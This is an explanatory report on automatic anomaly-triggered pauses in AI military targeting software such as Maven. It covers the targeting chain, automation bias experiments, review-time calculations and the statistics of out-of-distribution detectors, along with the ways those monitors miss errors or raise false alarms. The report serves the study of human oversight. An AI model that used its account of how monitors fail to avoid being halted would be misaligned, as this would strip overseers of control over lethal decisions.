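# Automatic pauses in AI targeting software: detecting anomalies, halting attacks and calling in humans

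## How AI targeting software works and where a pause would sit

Targeting software helps armed forces find, identify, rank or engage military targets. Some of it follows fixed rules that programmers wrote decades ago. Newer software uses machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in large sets of examples, and processes satellite images, intercepted messages and phone locations much faster than human staff can. An automatic pause is a proposed safeguard for such software. The program checks for anomalies, which are measurable departures from the data, conditions or behaviour for which its owners tested and approved it. When it finds one, it halts the affected recommendation or attack without waiting for an order and passes the case to a person who can resolve it. The pause's usefulness depends partly on where in the targeting process it occurs.

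### From sensor data to damage assessment

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) teach a sequence of find, fix, track, target and engage for targets that turn up at short notice. This sequence is part of the fifth phase of a six-phase cycle, which in a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the results. Italy attached a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), insisting that positive identification of short-notice targets happens in the "fix" step. Six simpler steps are enough to show where a pause would sit: sensor data, identification, nomination (the software puts a target forward for attack), human decision, weapon release and damage assessment.

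*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, follows an invented target, a man called Christo in a town under enemy surveillance. Airwars wrote it to show how things go wrong, so it doesn't show how often they do, but the group says advanced militaries already use every technology in it.

In this scenario, algorithms compare satellite images over a month and flag twelve sites with unusual activity, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Engineers also call this "anomaly detection", but the software is working as intended when it flags unusual activity. For a pause, an anomaly is a sign that the software may be unfit for the case it is handling. Other software logs every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text in a regional dialect that the analyst cannot read, and the automatic translation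 contains the words "launching soon".

The next step is identification. The software matches the phone to Christo and scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, which meets the cut-off of seven. The analyst has three minutes to look through the posts, contacts and location records behind the score, skips some of them and confirms it. In practice, the software often identifies objects instead of people. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps runs algorithms that pick out missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships in satellite images. The detections appear on the whole staff's screens in real time, according to the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

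Software can correctly detect an object without establishing what it is doing there. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. During the raid, the software correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died, and the third lost an arm. The survivor said they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

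In the story, a drone arrives over the community centre. Its software uses size and gait to label the figures loading crates as military-aged males, and the analyst recommends a strike before the trucks leave. Software can do more of the work of nominating targets than this. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, outlines a system that produces a ranked target list by itself, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target.

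At the human decision stage, a commander approves or refuses the attack, usually after software has drawn up a choice of weapons. In the memo's example, the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already on station. The software offers a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then have to weigh that harm against the chance of losing the target.

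The engagement starts with weapon release and runs from the order to the impact. Software can prepare and send the order. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists automating such follow-up steps among the six functions that define this class of system. Afterwards, sensors scan the site again and staff judge whether to strike a second time. This last check can easily miss an error made in the identification step, because a camera shows a collapsed building much more readily than it shows who was inside.

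### Two kinds of system, and the loop

Christo's pursuers used a decision-support system, which makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once somebody has activated it, selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. In such a system, nomination, decision and release become a single machine act, so a pause has to interrupt that act instead of a recommendation.

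The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators set them to. A decision-support system that sends out strike orders by itself also comes close to being an autonomous weapon.

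A system with a "human in the loop" acts only after a person approves, while one with a "human on the loop" goes ahead unless a supervisor steps in. Officials often promise a human in the loop. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the Pentagon's main AI programme, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Pentagon policy does not require one. The policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which she takes to mean something closer to supervision. That wording is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, does not cover decision-support systems.

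Having a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee much thought. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was formally in the loop throughout. He began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

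### The Maven Smart System

The programme in Manson's book is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for objects. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is now the best-documented targeting software in service. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024 the system drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each potential target, and people can validate the label. In a single interface, a user picks a target, compares the available aircraft or launchers by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* adds that blue outlines mark friendly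 forces and no-strike zones. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems.

Large language models came later. At the time of the Iran war, the software used Anthropic's Claude. These models let users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explained that they speed up the steps between a detection and a decision but do not find the targets.

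It is unclear how much the language models speed up targeting. GZERO Media gives Manson's figures as about 1,000 targets a day before the models and 5,000 after. CSIS traces the claim of a fivefold gain in speed to one anonymous official quoted in her book. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which used to run part of the programme, has claimed 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. That rate would produce 24,000 a day, nearly five times Manson's higher figure, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

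These figures are all for what the software can process, and the number of strikes is far lower. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026), citing CSIS, reports that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or a fifteenth of the 5,000. The rate of nominations determines how many cases the software must screen, and so how many false alarms (pauses on sound cases) people must clear. The harm from missed errors, meaning wrong nominations and engagements that don't trigger a pause, depends on the rate of strikes.

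*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the source of the often-repeated comparison in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell of about 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. As quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the study gives the ultimate goal as 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that load evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

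It is unclear whether accuracy has held up at this pace. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but gives no error rates. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, and Shabibi found no evidence that it had made targeting more accurate. Even so, Harper reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September.

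### The parts of an automatic pause

An automatic pause is often called a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts an electrical current when it runs too high. Stock exchanges borrowed the name for the trading halts they introduced after the 1987 crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes arms treaties that would oblige all sides to build a breaker into their military AI. It would trip when a conflict widens too fast, judged by such things as the number of combatants and fronts. A pause on anomalies is more modest, since it responds to trouble in one military's own software. The paper concedes that a battlefield has no central authority that could halt all sides at once, as an exchange can halt all its traders. A pause on anomalies avoids this difficulty because a military has that authority over its own systems.

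The mechanism has four parts, plus a way to start again. Christo's text message can serve as the example.

- The detector is the rule or model that measures whether an anomaly is present. Here it might measure how far the dialect lies from the language samples on which engineers tested the translation model.
- The trigger is the preset level of the detector's output at which the system pauses.
- The halt puts the case into a safe state, a waiting condition that the designers defined in advance. The analyst might still see the translation, for instance, while the software refuses to count it towards a nomination.
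- Escalation passes the case to a named person with the authority and information to resolve it. A translator could supply the missing information, but in Airwars' story the duty translator is unavailable, and a pause that ends at an empty desk is only a delay.
- Reset is the authorised return to operation, once somebody has checked the translation.

Christo's score of seven out of ten measures how closely he resembles the people the model has learned to class as enemy fighters. It doesn't show whether his case is quite unlike anything in the model's tests, because the model can give such cases high scores too. Raising the cut-off from seven to eight would make the software more selective about targets but no better at detecting unfamiliar cases.

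A pause could sit at any of the six steps, or at several of them.

| Step | What a pause would hold back | What could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | One suspect feed | Collection from the other feeds |
| Identification | The label on one person or object | Analysts' own study of the images |
| Nomination | The target's place on the list | Unaffected nominations |
| Human decision | The approval function and the weapon options | Surveillance and review of the evidence |
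| Weapon release | The outgoing order, or an autonomous weapon's attack | Tracking of the target |
| Damage assessment | A second strike, and nominations that rest on the same data | Checks on the first strike |

An early pause disrupts little because nobody is attacking yet, but at that point the software has no information about the weapon or the people nearby. By the time of release it has that information, including the larger blast radius in Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, but there may be only seconds left to use it. Early errors also spread, so once a detection has gone out to a whole staff, a halt has to reach every screen and target list where it appears. A platform like Maven, which joins most of the steps in one place, should make that easier than it was across eight or nine separate systems.

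### Documented features and proposals

No public account shows a fielded system with all of these parts. CSIS reproduces Palantir's list of six baseline capabilities for Maven, which range from battlespace management to generative AI. An automatic pause is not on the list, though Palantir describes the list as incomplete. Some of Maven's documented features could serve as components of such a system. People can validate the labels, the display outlines no-strike zones in blue, and Manson told Hendrix that every piece of data carries a tag that investigators could follow afterwards. The blue outline warns the user, but nothing published indicates that it blocks an order.

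Manson also told Bateman that a language model can check its own answer before giving it. How far the military has built in such guardrails is not public. In one weapons trial she recounts, an autonomous boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, threw the towing boat's captain into the water and turned towards him. The testing stopped and the team came up with safety procedures, which was a sensible response but one made by people rather than by software that halts itself.

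The evidence is thin either way. Much of the detail is classified, and Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that outsiders often cannot tell which technologies a given system contains, so a working pause could exist without their knowing. The closest published ideas are all proposals, including the treaty-based breaker. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep logs of what decision-support systems do, buy only systems that people can monitor, and fund research into "automated detection and control mechanisms". They list the last item under research and development, so they evidently do not think the Pentagon can buy it today.

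## Why pause on anomalies instead of adding an approval step

The argument for pausing on anomalies is that reviewers' time does more good when spent on the target nominations most likely to be wrong. If a person must approve every nomination, staff also spend time on the sound ones. When nominations increase faster than reviewers, each review gets shorter. A reviewer with little time can look only at what the software has already put on the screen, so their approval adds little evidence that the target is right.

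Pausing on anomalies helps only if the detector picks out likely errors better than chance, and how much it helps depends on the detector's rates of false alarms and missed errors. If anomalies have little to do with errors, a pause just moves human attention from one arbitrary set of cases to another.

In the earlier steps, the average review time is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each one works, divided by the number of cases. Maven's best-known selling points are smaller staffs and more targets, and both reduce that time.

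### The 86-second figure

A thousand strikes in 24 hours, the pace at the start of the US war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security website. That figure comes from dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by 1,000, which assumes that people work on only one target at a time across the whole campaign.

Real staffs work in parallel. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee, on the Pentagon's behalf, that Maven lets hundreds of people work at once. Presumably not all of them can approve an attack, but ten teams working side by side would have over 14 minutes per target, and a hundred would have nearly two and a half hours. Stanley also credits Maven with cutting the time it takes to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours, and even hours are far longer than 86 seconds. Staff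 can also approve targets before a campaign starts.

Other corrections leave even less time for each target. Reviewers have to look at the targets they turn down as well as the ones they approve, and 5,000 nominations a day would leave a single queue 17 seconds for each. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander may each need time to review an attack. However, the campaign's average pace of about 340 targets a day would leave a single queue just over four minutes for each.

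The 86-second figure therefore expresses tempo and doesn't show how long anyone in the Iran campaign spent on a target. The Army's goal for Maven implies 72 seconds per decision, which is a sounder calculation because it counts the staff, but nobody has shown that a unit works at that pace. The argument for selective review depends only on the trend towards fewer people handling more targets, not on either figure.

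### What a quick review catches

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people catch a machine's mistakes in a few seconds. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's, practised on five, and then judged ten more with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

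People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, these percentages mix good advice with bad, so they measure reliance on the AI, which isn't always a mistake. Relying on it is often sensible for someone who is guessing, and the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than tossing a coin.

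Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check each aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, and the results are adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. The cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes, so it could easily be a few percentage points out.

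The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust by far the more common failing. That figure is doubtful because the trial counts roughly equal all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they appear to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to switch.

Some participants learned that their adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", while others learned that the testing was still going on. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time with the tested adviser and 4.6% with the untested one, while the public switched at nearly the same rate with both (11.7% and 11.4%). This result bears more directly on pauses, because a pause similarly signals that the software is working outside the conditions it was tested in, and people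 with some military training seem to act on that information.

None of these participants was a working targeteer, and no lives depended on their answers. The cadets were volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, who typically finished the survey in 12 minutes and earned a little course credit. They took it in 2025, three years after the public did, and chatbots had become common in between.

The advice was also wrong about half the time, which no army would accept in a fielded system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones. Targeting staff who have seen the software get hundreds of cases right may therefore be less watchful than the cadets were.

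Trained specialists may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online gig workers on tasks in which they had no stake, while all four that did not find it used specialists doing work like their own. However, the artillery targeter who stopped questioning Maven was also a trained specialist.

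The effect of time pressure on automation bias is less certain than advocates of slower decisions suggest. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the bias intensifies as decision time shrinks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, says the evidence is mixed and the effect may depend on the task. People switched about three percentage points more often in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, but the rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible.

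The argument does not require a large bias. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that people under time pressure struggle to verify the software's recommendations independently. Even alert reviewers have little to check a recommendation against if they see only the model's own images and score.

### Approval, delay or pause

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a minimum delay of five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that cannot wait that long. The group's shorter statement of the idea, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, cites Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds. It also words the rule more broadly, requiring five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation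 and the attack, which would cover decision-support systems too.

The number comes mainly from research on drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers who had less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness of their situation, and the benefit of extra time diminished after about seven seconds. An upper limit comes from research on telling friend from foe in combat, where position updates that arrived ten seconds late made identification significantly worse.

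The comparison with driving is weak because a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen. The analyst in Airwars' story needed a translator, so five more seconds looking at the screen would not have solved the problem.

The group calls time a "necessary but insufficient" condition, alongside training, good displays and a command culture that encourages doubt. It doesn't claim that five seconds would have saved the British Tornado jet that a US Patriot battery shot down in 2003, when the operator had less than ten seconds. At the pace of the Iran campaign, a five-second rule would seldom have made any difference, since even the pessimistic figure of 86 seconds is 17 times as long. The rule is useful because it prevents a machine from attacking before anybody can react.

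A pause on anomalies differs from the other two designs because it gives the reviewer a reason for suspicion as well as time.

| | Approval of every case | Five-second floor | Pause on anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases it slows | All | All except exempt defences and waivers | Those that reach the trigger |
| Time for the reviewer | Whatever the workload allows | At least five seconds | As long as the case needs, if the target can wait |
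| Reason for suspicion | None beyond the usual display | None beyond the usual display | The anomaly itself |
| Errors it can catch | Those a reviewer can see in the time | Those a reviewer can see within seconds | Those that come with a measurable anomaly |
| Likely failure | Rubber-stamping | Waiting out the clock | Missed errors and false alarms |

The table also shows where approval is stronger. A reviewer may spot a kind of error that a detector would miss because its designers didn't think to measure it.

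### Operators as monitors

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that in combat a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors.

Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. They have to judge it by its movements, timing and surroundings. If those cues are regular enough to guide a person, he argues, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldiers are instead relying on intuition, stress and fatigue will distort it. Somebody also has to decide how many real threats to miss in order to attack fewer harmless vans. Santoro wants commanders and lawyers to make that tradeoff in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because individual operators under pressure will not make it consistently.

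Operators would monitor the system instead of approving each target. With the help of software, they would look for patterns of engagement that drift from what planners expected and for odd outputs that suggest a fault. They would step in when something was going wrong across the system.

That is close to a detector backed by a person. Santoro is more doubtful about handing over a single strange case. He asks why one hurried human would do better if a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data. That is a fair question if the human must decide at once, but a pause lets them hold off the attack while they wait, ask for another drone pass or find a translator. None of this requires better judgment than the model's. Still, his doubt implies that escalation is worth little unless the person has more time or more information than the software had.

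His plan also depends on people staying alert through long stretches when nothing is wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that such supervision turns into rubber-stamping under operational pressure. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay for the National Defense University, also call passive monitoring insufficient. These criticisms are a good reason to have software monitor continuously and impose the first halt itself.

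### What selective review would miss

When software flags some cases as doubtful, people will tend to assume that the rest are fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and other monitoring tasks, automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. This is the most important danger for pauses, but Kahn and colleagues could not test for it, because their participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Their experiment measures how people respond to bad recommendations.

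In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army reserve officer and data scientist, counts "The AI already checked that" among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. A detector that raises no alarm would give people another reason to say it. If their own checks became lax enough, a unit with automatic pauses could catch fewer errors than one without them.

Stale information is a likely example, since an old photograph can look normal to software. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that Pentagon investigators looking into the Iran war named outdated imagery and overreliance on Maven among the contributing factors.

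Talbert worries mainly about options that never reach a person. Software that shows a commander one "best" target has already discarded the other targets and the innocent explanations. Approving each nomination doesn't restore them, and a pause does so only if the person who receives the case can see what the software left out.

Human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to witnesses at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing in the US House of Representatives on 16 September. The witnesses included people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio (2026) reported their testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

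Americans for Responsible Innovation illustrate the point with an imaginary naval officer. She has time to read a confidence score of 94%, but not to ask what accounts for the other 6%. She authorises the strike and the system logs her approval, but the log proves only that she pressed a button.

This is a reason not to rely on approval, but it applies to pauses too. Whoever clears a paused case also presses a button, and so does one of Santoro's monitors who decides to let the system continue. A record of what the person examined, how long they took and how often people in that post say no would be better evidence of control.

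Detectors also cannot find every reason to pause. The War on the Rocks article describes an enemy commander, responsible for scores of deaths, in a compound that the attackers may lawfully strike. They have identified him correctly, and the expected civilian harm is within the limits. But he is also in secret talks about a ceasefire, and the compound stands near a site of great cultural importance. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. The software could work exactly as it did in its tests and trigger no pause, but the strike might still be a serious mistake, and a person has to weigh that. The laws of war also oblige attackers to verify their targets, whether or not the software has detected an anomaly.

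### Keeping approval and adding pauses

In decision-support systems, pauses make more sense as a filter before a commander's approval than as a replacement for it. The commander would still decide on every attack, but could not approve a paused nomination until a named person had resolved it. Annett and Giordano propose something similar, with mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, auditable decision logs, and closer human involvement where the risk is higher.

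Talbert also suggests small changes that could improve ordinary approvals. The person who finds a target would not be the one who authorises the attack. Analysts would record their own judgment before seeing the machine's confidence score, and the person approving a strike would give a one-sentence reason why the target meets the criteria now. He admits that these steps take staff and time, and that people under pressure will find ways around them.

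He also warns that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trial that supports this, in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort.

The War on the Rocks article proposes a second AI to act as a "live red team", testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could flag issues that an anomaly detector would never measure, such as the ceasefire talks, if someone had entered that information into the software. It would also give the commander another machine-generated assessment to defer to.

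None of these measures shows whether people have stopped checking the unflagged cases carefully. A unit could find out by sending a random sample of them for the same full review as paused cases. Reviewers would not know whether a case was sampled or paused, so they could not assume that it was sound. The errors they found would also help the unit estimate how many the detector was missing.

All of this takes hours that the software was supposed to save. Unless a unit also adds reviewers or accepts fewer nominations, the pauses will take time from its other approvals, which were already too short.

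## What the software can watch for

A detector can check the records behind a target nomination, the model's inputs and outputs, changes in the model's behaviour over days or weeks, and whether the model is being used within the limits commanders approved. Checking records and operating limits takes little more than subtraction and a map, but checking the model takes statistics, and researchers have published high error rates for some of those checks.

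### Source data

The software can pause when a record is older than a set limit. This check is appealing because an outdated record contributed to the US strike at Minab, in Iran. The software should measure age from when somebody last observed what the record describes, because if a clerk copies a ten-year-old entry for a building into a new database, the file may carry this year's date. If a target nomination rests on several records, the software should use the age of the oldest one that the nomination depends on.

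A single age limit won't suit all target information. A month-old photograph of a bridge is probably still good, while one of a parked truck may be useless within the hour. For buildings, the software would need one limit for location and a much shorter one for use, since a barracks can become a clinic. Even a record within these limits can be wrong.

Comparing sources can expose some of those errors. If an analyst has labelled a building as a warehouse and a list of health facilities shows a clinic at the same coordinates, the software can hold the nomination without working out which is right. This depends on the sources being independent. In Airwars' story, the trucks, the phone and the mistranslated text all point to Christo, so nothing conflicts. Two reports that go back to the same informant will also agree, and counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Manson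 says every piece of data in Maven carries tags, which could help if the software used them to trace reports to a common origin.

For protected sites such as hospitals and schools, the software needs three distances: from the target to the nearest listed site, from the point of impact to the edge of the weapon's effects, and the possible error in the target's position. It should pause if the first distance is less than the sum of the other two. For example, a school 120 metres away would cause a pause if the weapon's effects reached 80 metres and the target's position could be off by 50. The software has to repeat the check after somebody picks the weapon, because a larger munition can change the result. The check does not protect sites missing from the list.

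### Unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning models work best on data that resemble their training examples. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Maven's vision model was originally trained on images of Afghanistan and was little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine when Russia invaded. The programme had to collect satellite images of Ukraine and add them to the training data.

A detector can measure how unfamiliar an image is. A neural network turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the detector compares them with the features of the training images. One long-established measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes its name from an Indian statistician:

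D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's list of features and μ is the average list for the training images. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences that are common in the training data and more to rare ones. The superscript T turns the first list of differences from a column into a row, so that the result is a single number.

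Suppose the only features are a truck's length and width. The training trucks average 8 metres by 2.5, with standard deviations (typical spreads) of 1 metre and 0.25 metres. Longer trucks tend to be wider, with a correlation of 0.8. A truck of 9 metres by 2.75 is one standard deviation above average on both measures, and its D² is 1.1. A truck of 9 metres by 2.25 is just as far from average on each measure, so a check on each measurement separately would treat the two trucks alike. But the second truck is unusually narrow for its length, and its D² is 10. If the features follow a bell curve, fewer than one training truck in a hundred would score that high.

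Real features seldom follow a bell curve, so engineers need another way to decide how high is too high. A conformal p-value turns any score into a rank. The engineers set aside n sound cases that the model did not train on, called calibration cases, and score them all. For a new case,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A system that pauses whenever p is 0.01 or less would pause here.

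This method is attractive because it guarantees that false alarms will average no more than 1%, provided new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A new case's score is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. At 5,000 nominations a day, somebody would still have to clear about 50 false alarms.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Conditions in war often break this assumption. A snowfall or a new sensor is enough, and then the false-alarm rate could be almost anything. The 1% is also an average, so the rate in towns may be 5%. With only 50 calibration cases, the lowest possible p is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a trigger set at 0.01 would never fire. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector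 could satisfy it and still miss every error.

### Tests on aerial, satellite and radar images

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and an engineering firm, tested something close to this on radar images of ten types of military vehicle (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025). They trained classifiers on simulated images with heavy random noise added, and scored each new image by its distance from the nearest reference image. They set the cut-off so that about 1% of familiar images would exceed it. The detector flagged 1.3% to 1.6% of new images of the same kind, depending on which of four classifiers they used, and 16% to 32% of real radar images of the same vehicles.

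Up to a third of the real images were flagged, but the classifiers got 52% to 78% of the flagged images right. They also got 8% to 24% of the unflagged ones wrong. Rainey and colleagues conclude that an image's unfamiliarity is not a good indicator of whether a classifier will get it right.

The counts still show that the detector did better than chance. With three of the four classifiers, pausing on flagged images would have held up just under a third of the images and caught about half of the errors (47% to 56%). With the fourth, it would have held up 16% of the images and caught 23% of the errors. This advantage disappeared on simulated images without the added noise. The detector flagged 48% to 92% of those images, although the classifiers got more than nine in ten of the flagged ones right.

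Performance in the field could well be worse. The real images came from MSTAR, a collection released in the 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which presents a newer collection, warns that results under MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that radar recognition is solved.

Results on ordinary aerial photographs are no better. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a classifier on aerial scenes from the RESISC45 collection and tested it on the same kinds of scene from another collection, UCMerced. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Of six methods for flagging single images, the Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC, at 77%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

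If the reported error rate is read in the usual way, catching 95% of the unfamiliar images would have meant also flagging 85% of the familiar ones. Most pauses on the unfamiliar images would also have been false alarms, because the classifier still labelled 84% of those images correctly. Calculating the distance was fast, taking under 4 milliseconds per image once the network had produced the features.

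Detection also depends on the kind of object. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) removed one type of ship at a time from the training data and tested whether a detector could flag the missing type as unknown. They used two collections of satellite radar images, six pretrained models and four scores. The table gives the best AUROC that any combination achieved.

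| Ship type missing from training | FUSARShip images (about 1.5 m resolution) | OpenSARShip images (about 20 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 63% | 58% |
| Fishing | 66% | 84% |
| Tanker | 88% | 58% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they come from the combinations of model and score that turned out to work best. A navy would have to choose a combination without knowing which type of ship was missing from the training examples. Sharper images do not always help, since fishing boats stood out better in the coarser collection. Distance from the training examples produced the highest figures in the table, but it was often close to chance at spotting mistakes among the ship types that the model had learned.

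*OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, covering 189 types of scene and object in satellite, aerial and infrared images. Detection performance fell by about 20–30% when the images came from different angles, heights or resolutions, and by 30–40% when they came from a different type of sensor. The detectors often flagged familiar things as unknown. A new drone camera could therefore cause many pauses over objects that the software still identifies correctly.

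Detectors could also learn from images collected in the field. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) describes a method for satellite data that sorts such images into familiar and unfamiliar by their distance from known ones, then trains a second model on the sorted images. The second model learns any sorting mistakes, and it cannot be trained until field images have been collected.

### Low confidence and confident errors

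Most classifiers already attach a confidence score to each answer, so low confidence is the easiest trigger to add. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German defence company and a research institute, gives the example of a submarine's surveillance screen that warns the operator when the software needs help to classify a vessel. A fishing boat gets no clear score as either military or civilian, and a heat map shows that the boat's harpoon has raised its military score. This case suits a pause well because the score is low and a person can easily see what went wrong.

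Wrong answers often come with high scores, though. Classifiers usually compute confidence with a function called softmax, which converts raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a model has only three labels (launcher, gun and radar) and gives a civilian fuel truck raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 94% for launcher. Raw scores of 14, 11 and 10 would also produce 94%, because only the differences between them count. The 94% means that "launcher" fits much better than the other two labels, but the truck may still look little like a launcher.

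Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, show that a better model can make this problem worse. They trained a classifier on photographs of 50 types of aircraft and tested it on 50 others, using a confidence threshold to reject unknown types. Among the unknown aircraft that scored at least 90% confidence, the system accepted 48% as known types. With a stronger feature-extraction network, it recognised far more of the aircraft it had trained on but accepted 87% of the high-confidence unknowns.

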